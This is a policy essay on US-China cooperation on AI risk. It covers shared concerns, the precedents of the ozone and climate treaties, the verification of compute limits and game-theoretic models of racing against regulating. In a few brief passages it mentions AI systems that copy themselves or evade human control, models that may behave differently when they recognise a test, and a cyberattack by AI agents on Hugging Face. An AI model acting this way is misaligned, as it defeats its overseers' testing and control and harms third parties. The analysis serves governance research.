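If each country acts only on its own interests, their policies will be compatible only if both want to prevent the same dangers. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of shared concerns in what the two countries write for domestic audiences. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, party documents, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Bilingual researchers read them line by line, picked out 430 passages and sorted these by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of the authors then graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

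On risks, they found strong overlap about unreliable systems and about users not being told how a system works. Overlap was moderate on five more: bias, systems that fail in unusual conditions, models whose workings nobody can explain, weak cybersecurity, and dangerous capabilities such as helping to make weapons. It was weak only on privacy. There was less agreement on methods of governance. Both countries favoured consulting many stakeholders and using AI to improve safety, but overlap was only moderate on testing, audits and registration, and weak on liability and risk assessments.

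This is less encouraging for Sheehan than it first appears. The strongest agreement on risks concerns harms that each country could mostly handle alone, by Castro's test. On the dangerous capabilities that could hurt people across a border, the two sets of documents differ in important ways:

- Both mention chemical and biological weapons, but a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same category as gambling and pornography. American officials asked a different question, which was how much a model adds to what a would-be weapon-maker could already do.
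- A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 standard, then took the mention out of a later draft.
- American sources discussed systems that copy themselves or evade human control far more than Chinese sources did.

The comparison is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese documents may now understate Chinese concern. Thorbecke cites Concordia's finding that attention in China has moved from what AI systems say to what they do, and that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. A government's documents are also only a rough guide to how much it will do to prevent a risk. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that documents may not show how officials carry out a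 policy.

Preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists looks like the most promising shared interest. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has worked on it, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* mentions a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of such risks. Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, repeats Chan's argument, but it also quotes a political scientist at Bucknell University who calls it "a tall order" to agree on where and how AI can be used. The two governments might also disagree about who counts as dangerous, since Beijing could include dissidents.

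### Why Washington would act alone on ozone but not on climate

Two environmental treaties help test when self-interest is enough to make a government cooperate. The United States led the push for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that destroy the ozone layer. It refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the difference to what American officials thought each treaty would do for Americans.

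| What the United States would do | Benefit to Americans | Cost to Americans | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with Montreal along with everyone else | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | +$3,554 billion |
| Comply with Montreal alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | +$1,352 billion |
| Comply with Kyoto along with everyone else | $12 billion | $325 billion | −$313 billion |
| Comply with Kyoto alone | about zero | $325 billion | −$325 billion |

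The Montreal figures, in 1985 dollars, come from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which expected ozone loss to cause more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures, in 1990 dollars, from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. By these figures, cutting CFCs would have returned Americans about $65 for each dollar spent, even if no other country had joined in. Complying with Kyoto would have returned about four cents for each dollar spent if every party had complied.

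Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. He may be right, and some later estimates of the damage are much higher. But Sunstein claims only that officials believed one treaty was a bargain and the other a bad deal, and acted on that belief.

The ozone case is the best precedent for Sheehan's argument. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty, and American consumers had already halved their purchases. Neither required trust in other governments. But acting alone had limits. Without any controls, the ozone layer was expected to shrink by 15.7 percent by 2050. American cuts alone would have reduced that loss to 10.4 percent, and the treaty to 1.9 percent. By 2100, the expected loss was 50 percent with no controls, 49 percent with American cuts alone and 1.2 percent with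 the treaty. American cuts would have mattered less as other countries produced more of the chemicals. They delayed some of the damage, but most of the lasting protection came from the treaty, which included trade penalties and payments to poorer countries.

### Which of the two AI resembles

Sunstein suggests asking whether the countries that contribute most to a problem also have the most to lose from it. On climate change, they did not. One estimate put the damage from 2.5°C of warming at 0.45 percent of GDP for the United States and 0.22 percent for China, against 4.93 percent for India. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so the comparison can only be qualitative. The match between contribution and potential loss is probably closer for AI, because the two countries that build the most advanced systems also have a great deal that those systems could damage, but this varies with the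 kind of risk.

Misuse at home looks most like ozone. If an American uses an American model to attack an American hospital, most of the benefit of preventing the attack stays in the United States, and testing the model and blocking dangerous requests should cost little by comparison. But safety arbitrage weakens the case over time. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open source, so people anywhere can download and modify them. If those models are eight months behind American ones, as McGuire estimates, an American safeguard against a new danger may protect Americans for about eight months before attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Like the American CFC ban, the safeguard would only buy time, but that time is still worth having because hospitals can use it to repair their software.

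Accidents that cross borders fall somewhere in between. Suppose a safeguard costs the United States $10 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage worldwide. If $20 billion of that damage would fall on Americans, Washington has a good reason to require the safeguard. If only $5 billion would, it doesn't, even though the world would be much better off. So the case for parallel action depends on how much of the harm from a runaway system would fall on the country where it was built. Much of it might, as in the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents that Thorbecke discusses, where the victim was Hugging Face, another company based in the United States.

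Ozone was easy because a country could gain by acting alone. That is mostly not true of military AI, except in decisions to use nuclear weapons. An army that waits for a human to decide can lose its advantage, so acting alone can look worse than doing nothing. Sunstein points out that the United States expected to lose from Kyoto even if everyone complied, whereas both militaries might gain from restraint if they were sure it was mutual. Parallel action can't give them that assurance, and Chan doubts that either would accept binding limits for now.

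### What self-interest leaves out

The $5 billion case illustrates a wider objection, that a self-interested government ignores harm done abroad. Sunstein cites a study of American laws which inferred that they give a foreign life 1/200 the weight of an American one. A defender of parallel action can reply that a country that causes harm abroad tends to suffer for it. China could retaliate against the United States for damage that an American system did in China, whereas a poor country harmed by climate change cannot. Castro adds that a major failure would bring a global backlash and more restrictions on both countries' companies. This reply works only when people can tell whose system caused the damage, and it doesn't cover harm to third countries that are too weak to retaliate.

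Domestic rules may also address the wrong harms. Beijing wrote its early AI rules mainly to control information, and regulators can't learn anything about biological weapons risks from a test for forbidden political speech. Sheehan answers that regulators can use the same tools for new purposes. He says that Chinese regulators have already used them for rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots, and are starting to apply them to AI agents. Since they can require tests for political speech, they can also require tests for other dangers. Whether they will depends on their priorities, and talks could help by alerting them to a danger they had overlooked.

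The objection Sheehan takes most seriously is that parallel action may be too slow or too weak. He concedes that it "might well prove insufficient", in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) already asks the two governments to go further and explore slowing the most advanced work together. If safety requires slowing down, parallel action is unlikely to achieve it, because a government that slows alone fears losing the lead to its rival. Brundage, in *New Article with Grace Werner*, shows that self-interest can also lead to cooperation. He and Werner argue that since China will have powerful AI whatever the United States does, Americans have a strong interest in working with China to make sure both countries' systems are safe.

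The usual reply is that nothing faster is available. Chatham House (2026) judges binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI close to impossible at present, and thinks progress may come only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. That could mean waiting for a disaster. The history of ozone regulation offers a better reason for starting with domestic rules. Limits on CFCs gave American companies a reason to look for substitutes, and once they had made progress, they supported international controls. DuPont, the largest producer, wanted as many countries as possible to join so that production wouldn't move to those that stayed out. American AI companies under strict rules might also want the same rules for their Chinese competitors.

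The treaty, though, came thirteen years after the first scientific warning. In the meantime, the American ban helped make European companies the dominant source of CFCs, and people who worry about a race with China fear this kind of result.

### How rules at home can earn confidence abroad

Domestic rules may show a rival that a government means what it says about safety, which is difficult to do through diplomacy. In Kydd's terms, they can be a costly signal. A government that makes its own companies delay a profitable model until it passes a test accepts a loss that a government only pretending to care would rather avoid. It accepts that loss whether or not the rival does anything in return, so the rival has less reason to suspect a trick.

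A domestic rule works as a signal only if outsiders can see it, can see that officials enforce it, and also fear the danger it addresses. Strict Chinese censorship rules cost Chinese companies a good deal, but Washington learns from them mainly that Beijing cares about censorship. Washington would learn much more from a rule against releasing models that help with biological weapons, though that would give it confidence rather than trust.

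A government that asks other countries to adopt its rules may still be suspected of ulterior motives, even if it already follows those rules itself. In 1983 the United States began urging other countries to ban CFC sprays, which it had already banned at home. European officials later speculated that the Reagan administration wanted strict controls because American producers had secretly developed substitutes and stood to profit. Chinese officials have more reason than these allies did to question American motives, and Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. American rules would therefore probably reassure Beijing most if Washington adopted them without demanding that China do the same.

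Thorbecke similarly argues that if Beijing wants to help set global rules, it should first demand more of its own industry. An obvious start would be to require all ten leading Chinese developers to publish safety test results. This would demand too little of Beijing to be strong evidence of its commitment, but the results would be informative, and American researchers could repeat many of the tests because so many Chinese models are free to download.

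## The case that verification can take the place of trust

Dong bases her argument for cooperating before trust exists on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons without waiting to trust each other. They used earthquake sensors, satellite photographs and inspectors, so neither had to rely only on the other's good intentions. She wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to develop similar ways to check compliance for AI.

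Dong thinks both governments have good reason to reject the assurances they now get. American institutions write most of the standards for judging dangerous models, so Beijing can't separate the results from the interests of American companies. Washington is little reassured by a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check. A test designed by both countries and repeatable by a third party would partly answer both complaints. Dong's proposal isn't neutral, because it would also give China a say in standards that Americans now write, but Washington would gain something from it too.

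She would test models before release for the ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. Cryptography can help prevent faked results. It lets a company prove to an outsider that a computation took place without revealing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model.

Dong admits that AI is harder to inspect than weapons. Models are opaque, so an inspector can't tell what one will do by examining its internals. Companies update them quickly, so a certificate may soon describe a model that nobody uses. Unlike a missile, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which is probably the worst of these problems. Dong concludes that checks would have to be continuous, and she calls verifiable safety "still at an early stage". She also expects governments to keep arguing about where to draw red lines and whose test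 data to use.

### What inspectors would need to find out

A test tells inspectors about the model in front of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what else a government would have to check. They assume that each side declares its large groups of AI chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have four questions to answer:

- Did the declared work happen as described? A company might say that it trained one model when it really trained another.
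- Does the declared work obey the rules? An honest declaration can still describe a model that fails a danger test.
- Did the declared chips also do work that nobody declared?
- Does the country have other large groups of chips that it left out?

A verification arrangement is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater will exploit whichever question the inspectors are worst at answering. Dong's tests and records mostly deal with models that a company admits to having, so they would do little good if the dangerous model were in an undeclared building.

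Baker and colleagues would look for hidden work by accounting for chips, because chips are harder to hide than data or algorithms and have fewer other uses than electricity. Chips also have few manufacturers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the goods nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But he assumes the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing. He says the case for chip controls would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need, or if companies learned to spread training over many sites.

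### A draft agreement with numbers in it

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft agreement to stop companies from building AI that is much smarter than humans at everything, which the researchers think could kill everyone. They wrote it for governments that don't trust each other, so even readers who find this danger far-fetched can learn from it what verification would involve.

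They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. So they limit the computing used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Governments forbid it |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it beforehand |
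| Below 10²² FLOP | Nobody needs permission |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by Belfield's figures OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, twenty times what the draft would allow. Companies could keep running existing models, but they couldn't use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

Each country would have 120 days to bring any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists, and those chips would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Governments would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, and if they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them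 off.

Scher and colleagues chose such low limits partly because training keeps getting more efficient. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After four more years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Their draft would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, have inspectors interview researchers, and place auditors in some organisations. The research ban looks like the hardest part of the draft to enforce because, as they acknowledge, a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research.

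The draft is also weak where verification matters most, when a government suspects cheating. That government could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the request needs the agreement of a council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the source of the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, but a government might also use one to protect a military secret unrelated to cheating.

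### Six ways to check, and whether they work yet

Baker and colleagues group the available verification methods into six "layers". Each could in principle detect a violation on its own, so a violator would have to evade all six.

| Method | What it measures | Who measures it | What stays secret | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data the chip ran | The chip keeps signed records, and inspectors check them | Weights and data, through encryption | Early versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
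| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Devices that both sides have examined | Weights and data, if secured computers do the analysis | No, it needs development |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and similar signs | Sensors at the site, with secured computers to analyse the readings | Weights and data, if secured computers do the analysis | No, it needs development, though it could suit existing chips |
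| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about violations | Staff, who report in confidence | Everything outside a narrow, private report | Yes, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people's accounts hold together | Inspectors | Whatever staff decline to discuss | Yes, but good liars may get through |
| National intelligence | Informants' reports, intercepted messages and hacked files | Each government's own agencies | Only what the agencies fail to get | Yes, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

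The methods that work today rely on people, while those that would reveal the most about the computing need more engineering. Features inside the chip offer the clearest view of what it did, but they have a poor security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. If a hardware flaw were found after manufacture, owners might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors and taps avoid that problem because engineers can design them for security alone, and could fit some of them to chips already in data centres.

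Governments could start verifying sooner if they accepted more intrusion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most methods needed years of research but noted that access can often take the place of technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras right away.

They also favour a fairly simple method, which is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions need to send out very little. An operator could therefore connect 128 chips to one another with fast cables and to everything else with slow ones. The group could still run a chatbot but would be of little use in a large training run, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart thought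 this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Their estimates are from 2024, but Dong's verdict of August 2026 doesn't suggest the field has moved very far since.

### How an inspector might discover a secret training run

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s and says they only answer chatbot questions. In a 30-day month, the site can do 300,000 chip-days of work, where a chip-day is the work one chip does in a day. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days.

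The inspector first looks at the power meters, which show that the chips were busy all month. She then picks some of the declared chatbot work at random and reruns it on computers that both sides trust. This tells her whether the company described the work correctly and how much computing it took. Scaling up from the sample, she finds that the declared work accounts for only 250,000 chip-days. The remaining 50,000 would be enough for four prohibited runs, so she asks for an explanation, interviews the engineers and checks the network taps for the heavy traffic between chips that training produces.

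A more careful cheat does only one run, which takes up about 4 percent of the month's work. If the inspector's estimate is only accurate to within 5 percent, she won't notice it. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for bigger violations, involving thousands of chips over several months. Five thousand chips working for three months would do nearly forty times as much computing as the MIRI draft allows in a single run. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP instead, a secret run would occupy all 10,000 chips for almost four months, and inspectors might well detect it from power meters alone. Inspectors therefore need to see more when the limit is stricter. Slow cables between groups of chips could help, because they would make the secret run impractical even if the meters didn't detect it.

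The cheat could also avoid declared sites. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. By their figures, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could finish a prohibited run in 12 days, and one with 100 chips in about four months. The larger site's chips would use about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, which would hardly stand out in an industrial city.

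Inspectors would have to find a site of that size through records and informants. They could compare manufacturers' sales records with the declared lists of chips and try to trace any that were sold but not declared. Someone who installed the cooling might also tell them about the site. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the records would have large gaps from the start. A cheat could also split one training run among several small sites. For that reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for suspicious buildings.

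Even a successful search may come too late, because a trained model is a file that someone can copy and take elsewhere before inspectors arrive. How quickly inspectors need to detect cheating depends on what the cheater could gain in the meantime. McGuire's claim that a deal limiting China's AI would be "impossible to verify" therefore seems about right for small training runs, at least with current methods, but too sweeping for the very largest.

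### Missiles that inspectors watched and germs that they didn't

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, shows how much difference inspectors can make. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, and each had sent inspectors to check the other's compliance.

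The treaty also allowed thirteen years of inspections at sites that had produced the missiles. American inspectors were stationed at the gates of a Soviet factory in Votkinsk, which had made the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted missile with a similar first stage. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they couldn't enter the factory. They learned what they needed to know without learning most of the factory's secrets.

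Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new missile that the treaty banned, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. American intelligence agencies had found the evidence without inspectors, but Russia kept the missile. A government can learn through verification that the other side is cheating, but it then has to decide how to respond.

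The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and, like the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, relied on each government's word. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet biological weapons programme went on to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty's members have agreed to exchange some information, but they have never agreed on inspections.

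The comparison is especially useful because both treaties applied to the Soviet Union under Gorbachev. His government destroyed its missiles in front of American inspectors while its scientists continued to work on germ weapons. Reagan's trust in him, which is central to Wheeler's account, did not stop that work. This is good evidence for Dong's argument.

The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because Gorbachev had already decided he could do without the missiles. Germ weapons are also easier to hide, since the same equipment can make vaccines. When American and British experts visited some Soviet laboratories in 1991, they left with strong suspicions but no proof. Inspectors might not have stopped the programme even if the germ weapons treaty had provided for them.

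Large AI data centres are like missiles in that they are expensive, conspicuous and countable. But the computing inside them is more like biology, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. An x-ray could distinguish an SS-20 from a similar missile that was permitted, but racks of chips look the same whatever they are computing.

Software also raises a problem that neither treaty had to solve. An inspector who watches a missile being cut up knows that it is gone, but a company that deletes a model in front of an inspector may have another copy. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more training than the MIRI draft would allow, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues try to stop anyone from training much stronger models rather than recall these. That is probably the right place to apply the lesson of the INF Treaty, because the treaty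 is a poor guide to checking a promise to destroy a model that already exists.

### Whether verification needs trust of its own

A government that lets in inspectors risks letting in spies. Soviet leaders refused on-site inspections for decades for this reason, and Gorbachev changed that policy before the INF Treaty. Someone who believes trust must come first could argue that verification replaced trust only after relations had begun to improve.

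The risk is arguably greater with AI. A spy who steals a model's weights has the model itself, whereas one who steals missile plans still needs a factory. A device that one side installs to monitor a network could secretly copy data or sabotage the chips. Even a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, although Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

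Proponents reply that inspectors can learn whether a country is obeying the rules without learning much else. Baker and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the inspecting country supplies and guards a small group of computers, and the inspected country controls the room around them. The inspected country brings in its model, the computers test it, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" leaves the room. Because the inspecting country guards the computers, it knows that nobody has tampered with the test. A one-word answer is also too short to smuggle out a whole model, which protects the inspected country. Both governments could agree on a simple public design for the monitoring devices, take some apart at random and keep all of them off the internet.

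These methods reduce the need for political trust, but they require confidence in the equipment. An American company designs most of the world's AI chips, so Beijing might fear hidden flaws in them, and Washington would fear the same of Chinese chips. Engineers can at least inspect a device directly, unlike a foreign government's intentions. But the methods that best protect secrets need the most development, while interviews and resident inspectors, which are available now, expose more. Governments that feared each other's spies would therefore have to wait longer for verification.

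Prior trust can matter as much when a reading is ambiguous as when an accident looks like an attack. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the sensors at a data centre show slightly more power use than the declared work explains, the inspecting side should first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and only later demand that the operator pause the chips. This would often settle the matter, but only if the inspected side answers questions that it could refuse to answer.

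Methods that rely on people may also work better in the United States than in China. An American engineer who reports a secret project can turn to courts and newspapers, while a Chinese engineer who does so takes a much greater personal risk. The MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but they would have to get out of the country first. The difference in risk lends some support to Dodge and Hochberg's warning that an agreement would bind Americans more tightly than the Chinese. It is also a reason to prefer counting chips and reading meters, which don't require anyone to take that risk.

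Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, and the two governments could run one without putting much at risk. They might choose a data centre running only old models that anyone can download, have one team hide a training run there and let inspectors from both countries look for it. Each government would find out how much the methods miss before it had to rely on them or use them near its secrets.

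## When fear of the other side's lighter rules decides the matter

Checking whether a rival is complying is useful to a government only if the answer would change what the government does. Some rules do enough good at home that a country should adopt them whatever its rival does. Others require a country to give up so much that it would be tempted to drop them even if it knew its rival was complying. A small model can help show where trust makes a difference. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are made up because nobody has measured the real quantities.

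### Two countries that can regulate or race

Each country either regulates its AI companies or races. Four quantities determine how well it does:

- d is the benefit that a country gets at home from regulating, such as fewer accidents and less crime.
- c is the cost of regulating alone, mainly the ground a country loses to a rival that doesn't slow down.
- g is the gain from racing while the rival regulates.
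- e is the spillover that the rival's regulation spares you.

| | Rival regulates | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You regulate | d + e | d − c |
| You race | e + g | 0 |

If the rival regulates, regulating is better than racing when d is greater than g. If the rival races, regulating is better when d is greater than c. In a single round, spillover (e) doesn't affect a country's choice, because its own rules don't reduce harm from the rival's systems.

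| How the benefit at home compares | Best choice | Does it help to expect restraint from the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| d is above both c and g | Regulate, whatever the rival does | It makes no difference |
| d is above g but below c (assurance game) | Regulate if the rival is likely enough to | Yes |
| d is below both c and g (prisoner's dilemma) | Race, whatever the rival does | It makes no difference |
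| d is above c but below g | Do the opposite of the rival | No, it is a reason to race |

Long safety tests before a model's release could well belong in the second row, where fear of the other side's lighter rules decides the matter. Rules that stop chatbots from helping criminals at home probably belong in the first row, and waiting for a human decision in fast-moving combat may belong in the third.

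### How sure a government has to be

In the assurance game, let p be the probability that the rival regulates. On average, regulating yields p(d + e) + (1 − p)(d − c) and racing yields p(e + g). Regulating is better when p is above (c − d)/(c − g).

Suppose c is 8 and g is 2. If d is 4, a government should regulate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 67 percent. If d is 6, the chance only has to be above 33 percent, and if d is 9, the government should regulate whatever it expects its rival to do. A government with no idea what its rival will do might put the chance at 50 percent, so it would regulate if d is 6 and race if d is 4. Learning that the dangers at home are greater than it thought can therefore lead a government to regulate, even if it trusts its rival no more than before.

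The belief required here is confidence rather than political trust. If Washington is 70 percent sure that China's own benefit from regulating is 9, it can expect China to regulate, and that is enough for Washington to regulate even if its own benefit is 4 (d = 4). This is a simple version of Sheehan's argument. It works less well if China's benefit is also 4, because Beijing will then regulate only if it expects Washington to, and each government has to guess what the other expects.

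A government may remain unsure what its rival will do even after the rival promises to regulate. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player in this kind of game may want the other to cooperate regardless of what he plans to do himself. A government that intends to race still gains e + g if its rival regulates, so it has reason to promise restraint. Its promise is therefore weak evidence of its plans, which is why Kydd's costly signals matter.

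Overestimating the cost of regulating alone can also make trust seem necessary when it isn't. Suppose d is 6 and officials believe that regulating alone would cost 8. They will regulate only if they see at least a 33 percent chance that the rival will too. If the true cost is 5, they should regulate whatever they expect the rival to do.

Some company leaders have described their position as something like an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted anyone could enforce such a deal. These answers are weak evidence of an assurance game, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a general pause to a general race, and would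 have reason to sound willing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about how people behave under this pressure. Paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Appetite for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also drove them. However, the volunteers bore the risk of their own choices, so the experiment provides little evidence about a danger that both sides share.

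### How to need less trust

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the underlying problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The steps one state takes to protect itself often make others less safe. The others respond in kind, and all can end up worse off even if none wanted to attack. Jervis looked for changes that would make cooperation more likely between states that remain suspicious of each other. These changes can raise the gains from mutual restraint, reduce what a state loses by restraining itself alone, or reduce what the other state gains by exploiting that restraint.

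In the model, with d at 4 and g at 2, reducing c from 8 to 5 lowers the belief that a government needs from 67 to 33 percent. Regulators could reduce c by making safety tests faster, or by writing a rule that lapses after a year if the rival has not adopted a similar one.

Jervis also asked whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade another country, so building one need not frighten the neighbours. Advanced AI is harder to classify, since a model that finds software flaws can help either to repair them or to exploit them. Many safeguards are easier to recognise as defensive, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, which threatens no other government.

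### When both sides would rather cheat

Sheng (2025), in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, calls AI governance between the two countries a prisoner's dilemma and says that a lack of trust prevents them from working together. These claims conflict if the countries choose only once, because a country in a prisoner's dilemma does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will regulate, so trust alone would not help. If distrust is the obstacle, the countries are in an assurance game, where each prefers to regulate as long as the other does. But Sheng also thinks that sustained dialogue can lead to agreements "even without immediate trust", which is more plausible if the countries face the same choice repeatedly.

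The best-known work on repeated dilemmas is Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. The winner, called tit for tat, cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with more than sixty entries, although the entrants knew about its first victory. Axelrod also described British and German soldiers in the First World War who held their fire in quiet parts of the trenches, partly because they would face the same enemy the next day. He concluded that cooperation depends less on trust than on how long the players expect to keep dealing with each other.

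The model shows how this could work. Suppose both countries agree to regulate, and that if either catches the other cheating, both race from then on. A cheat gets e + g instead of d + e in each round until its rival finds out, and nothing afterwards. Let δ be the weight that a government puts on the next round compared with this one, and k the number of rounds before the rival detects cheating. Cheating does not pay if

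δᵏ ≥ (g − d)/(e + g).

If d = 4, e = 3, g = 12, c = 8 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 8/15, or about 0.533. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.590 and 0.9⁶ is 0.531, cheating has to be detected within five rounds. Keeping the agreement forever is worth 70 to each country. Cheating is worth about 61 if the rival finds out after five rounds, and slightly more than 70 if it finds out after six. If a round lasts three months, inspectors have fifteen months to detect cheating, which is much easier than catching every violation immediately.

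Spillover matters here, although it didn't in a single round. If e were 12 instead of 3, inspectors would have ten rounds, because a country that cheated would lose more when its rival stopped regulating. Countries that can hurt each other badly by accident may therefore find an agreement easier to keep.

Racing forever is the harshest response available in the model, so a milder one would leave inspectors less time. It is also dangerous, because one false alarm would end the agreement for good. Tit for tat has a similar weakness, since if one player mistakes an accident for a betrayal and retaliates, the two can keep punishing each other in turn. This is close to Xiao's worry about AI accidents, and repeating the game doesn't remove it.

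Repetition also fails to deter cheating if one side expects a decisive lead, one so large that its rival could no longer punish it. Suppose inspectors catch the cheat after only one round, but the head start might settle the contest permanently and give the winner 15 in every later round. By the same numbers, cheating is the better choice if the chance of this is above about 41 percent. Faster inspection can't help much, because the cheat doesn't fear being punished once detected. A country that thinks its rival is making this calculation has reason to race first.

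*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments choosing between pausing and racing at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If everyone knew what it took to build superintelligence, the front-runner might be confident enough to race. Uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning, which makes restraint more attractive.

### What each side should know about the other

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams that are each tempted to skimp on safety to build a powerful AI first. In this model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. More teams, or more enmity between them, can also increase the danger.

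In that model, the team with the best performance always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also affects who wins. Two states divide their effort between speed and safety, and the winner then uses the technology. The less effort the winner put into safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states equally.

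When states can see each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and both have room to be careful, or that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that public knowledge of capabilities reduces risk overall unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance nearly guarantees victory.

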